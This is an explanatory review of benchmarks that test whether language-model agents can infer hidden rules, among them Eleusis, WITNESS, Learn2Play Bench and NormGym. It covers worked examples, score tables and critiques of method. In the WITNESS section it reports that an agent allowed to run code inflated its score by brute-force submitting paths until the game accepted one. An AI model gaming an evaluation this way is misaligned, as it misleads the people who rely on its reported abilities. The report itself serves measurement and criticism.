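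The remedy changes the prompt and the output limit. A template makes the model list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases. Worked examples show how to solve the problem without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) cuts off long reasoning. In chess and dice, the combination raised accuracy on several special rules by 20 to 40 percent. The limit alone brought moderate gains. Steering a model away from arithmetic is risky in general, since all four special dice rules are about numbers, such as whether the total is prime.

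### An example with a knight's move

One of these special chess rules, which lets a piece move any distance along a row or column and then exactly two squares up or down, can help a tester separate default knowledge from induction. Suppose a transcript shows the piece moving on an ordinary board from d4 to e6, and later from e5 to d3. Both moves fit the knight's rule and the special rule. On an empty board, a knight can reach 8 squares from either starting point, while the special rule allows 20. If players pick legal moves at random, each observed move is 2.5 times as probable under the knight's rule. After two moves, an ideal learner with no initial preference favors the knight's rule by 6.25 to 1.

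Then the piece goes from a2 to e4, four squares across and two up. A knight can't make this move, so the ideal learner drops the knight's rule at once. The tester now places the piece on c3 and asks about two squares, e4 and f5. A knight could reach e4 but not f5, which is three across and two up. Of the two, the special rule allows only f5.

| Is e4 legal? | Is f5 legal? | What the model has probably done |
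|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Kept the knight's rule despite the third move |
| No | Yes | Inferred the special rule, or one that gives the same answers here |
| Yes | Yes | Stretched the knight's rule to allow exceptions |
| No | No | Copied the exact shapes of the moves in the transcript |

A question about d5 would not distinguish the two rules, because both allow it. For a model that answers "yes" and "no", a control that states the special rule can show whether the model still follows the knight's rule.

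### HERO'S JOURNEY and examples that determine the rule

If the transcript had ended after two moves, the knight's rule would have been a sensible answer, and marking it wrong would have been unfair. The benchmark *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the examples to contain enough evidence to recover the rule.

The benchmark is a set of text adventures. In a typical one, the agent has to buy a weapon, travel to a castle and defeat its guardian. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class (such as ranger or merchant) and role (such as prophet or berserker), but the prompt doesn't state the rule. The agent reads accounts of earlier adventures, mixed with four that follow no pattern, and then faces a guardian whose combination of class and role is not in the accounts. It learns the rule mainly from these accounts rather than from its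 own moves. A wrong weapon fails, so the game enforces the rule rather than a community.

In the simplest task, class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is the weapon's size. Suppose a ranger-prophet requires size 4, a ranger-berserker size 3 and a merchant-prophet size 3. Replacing the prophet with a berserker lowers the size by 1, so a merchant-berserker must require size 2. If the accounts covered only ranger-prophets and merchant-berserkers, the agent could not work out how much each class and role contributed. Zheng and colleagues' identifiability condition therefore requires a chain of shared classes and roles that connects all the examples. In another task, one role is an exception and always requires the same weapon. The accounts must show this role with at least two classes, since otherwise the class could explain the choice of weapon.

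The condition does not eliminate every rival rule. A list that assigns an unrelated weapon to each combination would fit any set of accounts, so the agent must still prefer simple, general rules, as an ideal learner does through its prior.

Eight tasks cover four forms of rule, each applied once to the choice of item and once to hidden steps, such as a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The agent gets n attempts, where n is the number of options. Its score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency of (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where t is the number of the successful attempt, so a success scores from 1 on the first attempt down to 0 on the last. Lucky guesses can still score fairly well. The "random order" column shows the average score, calculated from this formula, for an agent that tries each option once in random order.

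| Hidden rule | Options | Random order | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item: class and role add up | 5 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Item: class sets size, role sets color | 9 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Item: class decides what role controls | 6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Item: one role overrides class | 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Steps: class and role add up | 3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
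| Steps: class sets action, role sets order | 4 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Steps: class decides what role controls | 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Steps: one role overrides class | 4 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

On three of the four item tasks, both models score far above guesswork and roughly match or exceed people. On the remaining one, the third, they score only slightly above guesswork. GPT-5.4-mini does worse than random order on every task with hidden steps. Averaged over all eight tasks, people score 0.64 and GPT-OSS-120B, the best of six models, scores 0.51. The human score is a rough estimate because it comes from seven people who tried one version of each task, while the models tried 20.

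Zheng and colleagues then varied the number of examples. On four tasks, scores broadly rose until the examples determined the rule and then leveled off, as one would expect from induction. On the item task where class decides what role controls, scores peaked with incomplete examples and then fell. An agent that simply picks an item it has already seen would show the same pattern, so the models may have been copying from the prompt rather than inferring the rule or relying on recall. Recall seems to play little part, since replacing the fantasy vocabulary with nonsense names made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini and slightly helped Qwen3.5-27B on item tasks.

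The researchers also asked each model to state the rule. Qwen3.5-27B graded the answers, and its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.71 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.41. On the first of the step tasks, Llama 4 scored 0 for stating the rule and 0.42 for performing it, the same score as a random order.

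Models did not always act on the rules they inferred. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right sequence of steps, its accuracy was 0.27 higher than its score for carrying the sequence out. Zheng and colleagues also had models propose a rule and revise it against counterexamples, much like the checking stage in Jin and colleagues' template. This method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.42 to 0.87 on the task where class determines size and role determines color, but none of the four methods they tried reliably improved performance on hidden steps.

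## Card games and text games whose rules are hidden

In HERO'S JOURNEY, agents learned mostly from written accounts of earlier adventures. The games below provide no such accounts, so an agent has to act, see what happens and decide what to try next. A newcomer who breaks a house rule learns in a similar way. Learning this way, unlike reading transcripts, requires choosing actions whose results can distinguish between possible rules.

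### Eleusis

Robert Abbott designed the card game Eleusis in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery. One player invents a secret rule about which cards are acceptable, and the others try to work it out by playing cards. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, turned it into a test for a single player. The model holds 12 cards and plays one each turn. The game either accepts the card, which then joins the main line, or rejects it. Every turn the model also writes down its best current rule, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to submit the rule as a formal guess. Fifteen models each played 78 rounds, three for each of 26 rules. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and its score is

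score = (31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

Louapre illustrates the game with the rule that colors must alternate. Suppose the five of spades opens the line, and the model considers that rule and three others: the suit must change, ranks may not fall, and only odd ranks are allowed. An ace counts as 1, a jack as 11 and a queen as 12.

| Turn | Card played | Last accepted card | Result | Rule that this eliminates |
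|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J♥ | 5♠ | Accepted | None |
| 2 | J♠ | J♥ | Accepted | None |
| 3 | 10♣ | J♠ | Rejected | The suit must change |
| 4 | A♦ | J♠ | Accepted | Ranks may not fall |
| 5 | Q♥ | A♦ | Rejected | None |
| 6 | 2♦ | A♦ | Rejected | None |
| 7 | 6♣ | A♦ | Accepted | Only odd ranks |

After turn 4, two rules still fit every result. The next two cards are both red and even, so they don't help the model choose between the rules, which both reject them. The six of clubs, which is black and even, shows which rule is correct. A model that then states the rule on turn 8 scores 23. It could have answered on turn 6 and scored 25 if it had played the six on turn 5. If it had guessed "only odd ranks" along the way, it would have finished with 21.

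To grade a guess, a second model translates it into code, and a program checks whether the code agrees with the secret rule on every possible card in 100 random continuations of the current game. This is fair to a model that has seen only part of the evidence. If the rule is "same color as the previous card" and the line starts with a red card, "only red cards" counts as correct, because no black card can follow. But the two rules would allow different cards in a new game that opened with a black card, so a correct guess doesn't always mean the model would handle a new situation.

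Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and the open model Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT-OSS 20B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest averages, between 11 and 12. Stronger models have appeared since, and nobody has measured how well people do under the same scoring.

### Guessing too early and too late

The score depends on both whether and when a model commits to the right rule. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97 percent of its rounds, the most of any model, but ranked only fifth. It made just 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but after finding the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 turns to submit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed too soon and lost many points to wrong guesses. When Louapre rescored the same games as if guessing were automatic and carried no penalty, GPT-5.2 Pro gained more than 6 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 3.5.

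Suppose a model's current rule is right with probability p. Compared with waiting one more turn, guessing now gains 1 point if the rule is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so the model should guess when p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above two thirds. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because a wrong guess also eliminates a rule. Most models guessed only when they reported a confidence of 8 or more, which seems too cautious.

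This caution helped the models because they were overconfident. When they reported 80 percent confidence in a rule, it was often correct only about 20 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a guess loses 1.4 points on average. GPT-5.2 Pro's confidence matched its accuracy most closely, so it had the least reason to wait and lost the most by waiting.

A newcomer to a group must also choose between acting on a tentative belief about a rule and continuing to watch. A test that records only whether the newcomer complied cannot distinguish an agent that never found the rule from one that found it but hesitated to act on it. Asking the agent at every turn what it thinks the rule is, as Louapre does, separates the two cases.

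The models' written rules also show a card-game version of over-imitation. In one round the secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, and the accepted cards were two sixes, two nines, two sevens and another nine. By chance, spades and diamonds had alternated. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs, but its rule also required spades in odd positions, diamonds in even ones, and no more than two cards of each rank. The third nine had already broken that last condition. Playing a single heart or club of the right rank could have shown that the suits didn't matter.

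Familiarity influenced the results even though the rules were secret. "Only face cards" was easier for the models than "only ace, two and three", although the two rules are equally complex as code. An ideal learner with a stronger prior for familiar categories would show the same pattern. The models also scored 25 on average for "only spades" and 20 for "no spades", which divide the deck in the same way. Eleusis therefore limits recall without eliminating it, since a model has to infer which rule applies but can draw on rules that people tend to invent.

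### Tests that could prove a rule wrong

The wasted cards in the worked game are an example of a general problem. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), the secret rule is a category of things. A player proposes three items at a time, along with its current hypothesis, and learns whether the items fit the rule. Suppose the rule is "animals" and the player thinks it is "birds". Every bird it proposes gets a yes, so it becomes more confident in the wrong rule. It makes progress only by proposing something that isn't a bird. The benchmark therefore measures, among other things, the share of a model's queries that could only confirm its hypothesis.

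A newcomer that believes in a stricter rule than the real one has the same problem. If the care home bans food only in the corridor, an agent that never carries food anywhere will never be penalized, so nothing will correct its belief. To learn that food is allowed in the lounge, it has to see somebody eat there or eat there itself.

Making agents test more often doesn't solve the problem. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. Each case listed several measurements, and the agent had to choose one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determined which measurements mattered and in which direction. Before each batch of decisions, the agent could invent cases and see how well each response would work. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. On a scale where random choice scores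 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62.

When the researchers required a minimum number of tests, agents ran an average of 54 distinct tests per episode, up from 34, but their average score fell by 2 points. When the researchers instead kept the agent's past decisions and their results in view, the average score rose by 9 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason fairly well from informative evidence but are poor at choosing which cases to test. They infer this from the two comparisons, as they did not measure how informative the tests were. The past decisions may also have helped because they resembled the cases still to come, which the agent's invented cases would not necessarily do.

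Agents were slow to notice that a rule had changed. In 36 percent of the relevant episodes, they described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change. They were also better at recognizing that a new measurement mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

### Witness: finding a rule and carrying it out

A failure in Eleusis almost always means that a model didn't find the rule or didn't commit to it. In a more demanding game, a model can know the rule and still lose. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of failure with a control in which the model is told the rule.

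The puzzles are modeled on the video game *The Witness*. An agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. The agent sees the board as text, moves in four directions and submits its path. If the path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the offending cells. The first five levels of each game introduce the rules on small grids, and later levels require more planning.

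Most of the games come from an automated pipeline. It keeps a rule only if removing it would allow additional paths, and a level only if random play almost never solves it. It also tests a set of plausible wrong rules, each of which must fail on at least one level, so the evidence should be enough to find the correct rule, as in HERO'S JOURNEY. Checking a rule against others in the collection can't guarantee that it is new to the models, however.

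The main measure compares an agent's efficiency with that of people who also had to discover the rules. For each solved level,

level score = (people's average number of actions / agent's number of actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15, and an unsolved level scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people therefore scores 0.25. Later levels count for more, and the total runs from 0 to 100. On 17 private games, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score over the first five levels, 36.4. It solved 24 percent of all levels, counting the 15 harder ones in each game.

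In the first control, Ning and colleagues wrote out the rules of eight other games in the prompt. A second control used a text of the same length that explained the buttons and gave general advice about testing hypotheses, but stated no rules. The last two columns give the number of runs, out of 40, in which a model solved all five levels.

| Model | Score, no extra text | Score, general advice | Score, rules stated | Runs solved, no extra text | Runs solved, rules stated |
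|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 25 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 30 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after some training | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 7 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 solved everything once it knew the rules, so its remaining difficulty was almost entirely in learning them. The rise from 59.9 to 97.8 somewhat exaggerates that difficulty, because discovering a rule takes actions that an agent that already knows it can skip. Even without the rules, Opus 5 solved all five levels in three quarters of its runs.

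Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, gained only 2.1 points. It couldn't turn a plain statement of the rules into valid paths, so even a correct inference would rarely have led to a solution. Its low score without the rules therefore shows little about its ability to infer them. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning for this test, which may have hurt the smaller model's planning.

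The last row shows the effect of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. Ning and colleagues trained the 27B model on 22 games, with a reward for each level solved and a small penalty for each response, but no reward for stating the rules correctly. At the training stage in the table, its score had risen by 8 points without the rules and by 38 points with them. Training seems to have improved its use of rules much more than its discovery of them.

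Some of the improvement carried over to new rules. On the private games, whose rules never appeared in training, the model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. On four outside tests of discovery, such as deciphering invented codes and choosing experiments that eliminate hypotheses, it gained an average of 4.1 points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 6.2). The same training did not improve a 9B model. The gains are small, but they suggest that training can improve in-context induction in general without teaching the particular rules a model will encounter later.

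Test scores can be misleading when agents can run code. With a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game, Claude Opus 5 could write and run programs, and its score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1. In many cases, however, a program had searched for the path or submitted one path after another until the game accepted one. When Ning and colleagues counted only levels that the model had solved without such help, and gave no credit for any level after the first one that failed this standard, the score fell to 4.4. That count is strict, since a program can also help a model test a hypothesis, but it shows how far an agent can get by trial and error when the game penalizes mistakes only lightly.

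### Learn2Play Bench: twenty games with unfamiliar rules

In Eleusis and Witness, the agent is told that there is a secret rule and has to work out what it is. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a goal and a list of possible actions in each of 20 text games. The agent plays each game several times and can carry what it learned from one episode to the next, but its weights never change. Many of the rules are novel, and some contradict common sense, so a model that relies on recall will often do the wrong thing.

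In the office game SynergyCorp, the player seeks promotions, which stealing a colleague's lunch can earn but hard work doesn't. The player has 30 actions to win over a series of bosses. Each boss prefers certain kinds of behavior. Eight types of object on the bosses' desks reveal these preferences, and four other types give no information. Repeating an action makes it less effective. Using buzzwords and taking a selfie while working overtime form a taboo combination, which wipes out the boss's approval and adds eight demerits.

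Ten of the 20 games, including this one, are "re-shuffled", meaning that the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rules stay the same. The other ten are fixed and repeat exactly, so an agent can improve by remembering which moves worked.

The tenth episode of SynergyCorp shows why re-shuffling matters. Three models met the same new bosses, and all three could learn what a particular boss liked, but only Claude Opus 5 used a general rule in this episode. It had learned what the desk objects meant, usually chose an effective action at once, and scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Claude Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's tastes from scratch and scored 67.

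In another game, the player chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes. In three of its five episodes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. It kept using a pattern from an earlier menu instead of the evidence about the king's tastes.

### The four measures and the scores

Fifteen games last five episodes each. The other five, which the researchers identified as harder in pilot tests, last ten episodes and count three times as much. Li, Qiu and colleagues express every score as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one, and run each agent three times from scratch. The table shows their four measures for an agent that scores 20, 40, 60, 60 and 80 in successive episodes.

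| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Max | The highest score in a run | 80 |
| Mean | The average score over all episodes | 52 |
| Learning gain | The average of the last episodes minus that of the first (two each in short games, three in long ones) | 40 |
| Learning slope | The slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per episode | 14 |

Gain and slope measure improvement between episodes, so they miss learning within the first one. An agent that worked out every rule in its first episode and then played perfectly could have a high mean and almost no gain.

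Except where noted, the models in the next table used OpenCode, an open-source harness with access to files and a command line.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
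| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Li, Qiu and colleagues stress that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent. But they chose those people by peak score, separately for each game, from a group of 21 to 30 college students. The best people's peak of 84.3 therefore combines the top result among many players in each game, while an agent's figure is an average over three runs. Taking the best of about 25 attempts would also raise an agent's peak. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher mean than the best people, 61.0 to 53.5, and the average participant reached a lower peak than all but one of the 31 combinations of model and method.

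The students explored differently from agents based on Opus 5. The three best players in each fixed game repeated less of their previous action sequence than the agents did. After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best in the next episode 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents. The 33 percent figure rests on only 39 drops and comes from players chosen for their high peak scores, which probably makes such recoveries more common.

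Re-shuffling slowed some models' improvement much more than others'. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when it replayed one version of each re-shuffled game, but by only 2.23 when the version changed each time. Claude Opus 5's rate fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the version changed. An agent can improve quickly in a fixed game by memorizing moves, so improvement across changing versions is better evidence that it has learned a rule.

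A high score doesn't prove that an agent knows all the rules. Kimi K3 reached an average peak of 92 percent in SynergyCorp, although its records contain full evidence for only three of the game's eight sets of rules. An agent can also know a rule and fail to plan around it. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly noted that an actor must not stay next to a scholar, then assigned rooms one at a time until no permitted room was left for the last actor. In the next episode, it kept some rooms in reserve.

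### Whether raw histories beat summaries

An agent that plays several episodes needs a way to carry its experience forward. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared six methods on three models. The simplest, called Memory, puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the prompt. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each episode. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that extracts the game state. A baseline carries nothing over between episodes. The researchers conclude that full records can support better learning than summaries, because the original evidence remains available when an early conclusion proves wrong.

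| Model | Method | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Full records | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 4.69 |
| Kimi K3 | EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 1.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 3.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full records | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | EvoTest | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 2.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reflexion | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 2.93 |
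| Average of three models | Full records | 57.6 | 44.5 | 11.4 | 3.04 |
| Average of three models | EvoTest | 58.7 | 43.7 | 6.2 | 1.71 |
| Average of three models | Reflexion | 60.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| Average of three models | No memory | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 | −0.10 |

The claim holds for Kimi K3, where full records lead on all four measures, although their mean equals EvoTest's to one decimal place and their lead in peak score is well within the variation between runs. It doesn't hold for Claude Opus 5, where EvoTest has the highest peak and mean and full records lead on no measure. Averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, full records lead on mean, gain and slope, while Reflexion has the highest peak. At most, these results show that keeping the whole record is a strong and simple option whose advantage depends on the model. It can also be expensive, costing about $3.09 per episode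 with Opus 5, compared with $1.17 for EvoTest.

The researchers' main example comes from GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems. An agent using EvoTest tried one combination of second-tier gems and failed. Its rewritten instructions for the fifth episode told it never to combine second- or third-tier gems, even in combinations it hadn't tried. Its score had already been stuck since the third episode, and the ban ruled out a combination that would have worked. An agent would make the same mistake with a house rule if it turned a single penalty into a sweeping ban. Li, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this case doesn't show that summarizing caused the overall differences. In another of their cases, Claude Opus 5, playing through OpenCode, also decided after a failed combination never to combine third-tier gems, even though its earlier episodes were still in the session, so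 keeping the evidence doesn't help if the model doesn't go back to it.

The baseline without memory between episodes averaged 33.0 points, so much of a typical score comes from general skill and from learning within a single episode. The evidence of learning between episodes is the difference between this score and the 44.5 for full records. A sixth method, which keeps only the steps from successful episodes, scored barely higher than the baseline, possibly because failures are often the best evidence about a hidden rule. These short series of episodes barely test whether an inferred rule survives in an agent's memory over long periods.

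### No group behind the rules

All three benchmarks test in-context induction with rules that models are unlikely to have learned in training, and Witness adds a proper control in which the rules are stated. But in all three, the feedback comes from the environment. Eleusis rejects a card much as a chess program rejects an illegal move. In Witness, a prohibited path doesn't solve the level. The bosses in SynergyCorp are part of the scoring system, although they look like a community, and a player who learns what they reward is pursuing its own promotion. None of these games shows whether an agent would follow an inferred rule when breaking it was the quicker way to its goal.

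The games also give better feedback than a newcomer usually gets from people. They respond to every breach in the same way, and Witness marks the cells where the path went wrong. People may miss a breach or not make clear which action they disliked.

The games also have no background agents to watch, so they can't measure whether an agent learns from others' compliance or copies their irrelevant habits. The agent has to learn from its own experiments, each of which uses up a turn or loses a few points. In a care home, by contrast, an agent that deliberately crossed a patch of floor to see who objects would disturb the residents, and they might remember it.

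## NormGym: a newcomer among agents who sanction breaches

In NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, the newcomer joins agents that already follow a hidden rule. They share a grid of 11 by 15 cells that represents a public place, such as a café, bank, library or hospital. The grid has room for six, eight or ten agents, depending on the rule. Each agent wears orange, green or blue to show its social group, and at every step it moves one cell or waits. The newcomer has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave through a door.

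The 50 hidden rules are arbitrary and belong to four families.

| Family | Number of rules | Example | What an observer must know to judge a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door | Where the agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive turns | What the agent did on its last turn |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step left of the counter, then straight away from it | Where the queue is and who is in it |
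| Allocation | 11 | Orange leaves by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door | The agent's color |

Formally, each rule is a function w that returns 1 for a permitted move and 0 for a breach. In the access example, w = 1 if x′ ≠ d, where x′ is the cell the agent moves to and d is the bottom door. In the procedure example, w = 1 if the agent waited on its last turn or waits now.

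Whenever an agent breaks the rule, the simulation automatically marks it with a red cross that everyone can see. Background agents therefore don't decide whether to punish. Unlike a care worker on a first day, the newcomer is told in its prompt what the red cross means, that a social norm may apply and that it should work out what the norm is.

Each agent's reward is

reward = 10 × goals reached − 0.1 × steps − 5 × collisions − 20 × breaches

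A newcomer that reaches both goals in 40 steps without a collision or a breach earns 16 points. If it saves ten steps by taking a forbidden shortcut, its score falls to −3. A test lasts at most 100 steps, so a shortcut can save at most 10 points, which is less than the penalty for breaking the rule. The prompt lists these rewards and penalties, so the newcomer has a reason to follow a rule once it has inferred it.

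### Two hundred steps to learn, then a fixed belief

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. Nearly all the background agents use a route planner that excludes any move that breaks the rule. One place in the community is reserved for an agent whose planner ignores the rule, so the newcomer can see both compliance and sanctions. Agents leave when they finish their tasks, and new ones replace them. When the newcomer finishes, it starts again but keeps its memory. At every step it writes down its current belief about the rule and its confidence, from 0 to 1.

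The newcomer then takes three tests in the café and three in a layout it has never seen, with its last belief fixed. It wears a different color in each set of three, so if it has learned only which door orange agents use, it will fail when it is green. The 50 rules give 150 tests in the café and 150 elsewhere.

The main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to reach both goals without a single breach. Compliance alone would be too easy, since an agent can avoid breaking most rules by never moving toward its goal. Li and colleagues saw roughly this behavior in some of the simple reinforcement-learning agents they trained for a million steps on each rule. Without penalties, these agents almost always completed their tasks in the café. With penalties, they waited on 55 percent of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited. Their joint success was only 8 or 13 percent,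 depending on the type of network.

By contrast, a planner that ignored the rule and took the shortest path reached its goals in every test and broke the rule every time.

### How often the newcomer succeeded

The table shows joint success in percent, first in the café and then in the new layouts.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
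| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 / 44.4 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 / 36.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.5 / 14.6 | 15.2 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 / 100 | 84.8 / 84.8 | 91.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 88.7 |
| Best person on each rule (25 rules) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 88 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 88 / 88 |

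GPT-5.6 Sol failed mostly because it had not found the rule. In the stated-rule control, telling it the rule eliminated more than four fifths of its failures in the café. The difference was largest for queues, where its joint success rose from 20.8 to 91.7 percent. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not tested with the rule stated, but they scored 96 and 90 percent on the tasks themselves, so they probably failed for the same reason.

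The four smaller open models had joint success rates between 0 and 3.3 percent. But none scored above 50 percent on the tasks, so they might have failed even if they had known the rules.

The human figure of 88 percent counts only the best performance on each rule, not the average. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random half of the 50 rules, so about four people tried each rule on average. If each attempt had only a 41 percent chance of success, the best of four would still succeed on 88 percent of rules, since 1 − 0.59⁴ is about 0.88. Li and colleagues included people to check that the rules were learnable, and the figure shows that most of them were. It does not show whether an average person would do better than Opus 5.

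The differences between models are also less certain than they would be with 150 independent tests. Each model learned each rule only once, so all its tests on that rule depended on the same belief. If the three tests in a layout always had the same result, the standard error of Opus 5's score would be about 7 points. Its 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be partly luck. The figures for single families are even less certain, because each family contains only 11 to 16 rules.

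Overall scores fell by only 3 to 7 points in the new layouts. This is good evidence that the models had learned rules and not just routes, although GPT-5.6 Sol lost 25 points on access rules.

### Which evidence changed the newcomer's belief

Li and colleagues also tracked what the newcomers believed. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each of 70,000 written beliefs, including some of its own, with the true rule and scored it from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (the same rule in other words). Thirty people reviewed a sample of the scores, agreeing with 70 percent and disagreeing with 14 percent. They saw the model's score and reasons before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

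The newcomer's beliefs improved most after it broke the rule, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. People who took the test mostly said they had learned by watching others, or equally by watching and making mistakes.

Some of this pattern is reasonable, since an ideal learner also learns more from being penalized for its own breach than from seeing another agent penalized. Many compliant moves are uninformative too. If the rule is about doors, for example, an agent in the middle of the café moves just as it would without the rule, so an average compliant move would barely change any learner's belief.

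The newcomer sees hundreds of compliant moves in 200 steps, and the evidence from the informative ones should accumulate. The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* acquired most of its group's norms from behavior alone. In NormGym, by contrast, the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then leveled off well short of the true rule. The models kept breaking rules and receiving sanctions for the remaining 150 steps but improved little.

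### A belief that survived 173 counterexamples

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. It kept this inference from step 40 to step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves in that time without a sanction. It revised the inference only when it received a sanction itself.

If the belief were true and each breach had an independent 10 percent chance of being sanctioned, the probability of 173 unsanctioned breaches in a row would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1.2 in 100 million. With a 1 percent chance of sanction, the probability would be 18 percent. The belief was therefore plausible only if the group almost never enforced its rule, but the red crosses on other agents were evidence that it did enforce one.

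There were about three counterexamples per step. If the group had sanctioned one breach in ten, ten steps of counterexamples should have divided the odds of the belief by about 25. The group in fact sanctioned nearly every breach, and at that rate a single counterexample would have been almost enough to reject the belief.

### What the newcomer could remember

Language models may be poor at learning from others, but the way NormGym presents the evidence could also produce this pattern.

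At each step the model receives a picture of the scene, a list of everyone's current positions and a memory of the last ten steps. For each of those steps, the memory records where everyone was, what the newcomer did and why, and whether the newcomer was sanctioned. A separate list keeps up to five older steps in which the newcomer was sanctioned.

The memory does not record sanctions against other agents. These appear only as red crosses in the current picture and are lost when the picture changes, unless the model mentioned them in its reasoning. By step 96, most of the 173 moves had dropped out of memory. The memory still showed where agents had been in the last ten steps, but not whether any had been sanctioned for going there.

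| Evidence | How the model learns of it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own breach | A red cross, a note in the prompt and a loss of 20 points | Ten steps, then possibly longer in the separate list |
| Another agent's breach | A red cross in the picture | One step, unless the model mentions it |
| Another agent's compliance | A change of position with no cross | Positions for ten steps, the missing cross for one |

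The evidence that changed beliefs most was also stated most clearly in the prompt and kept there longest. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the asymmetry comes from the models and how much from their memory. A fairer comparison would give the model a complete written log of every agent's moves and sanctions, but Li and colleagues report no such run.

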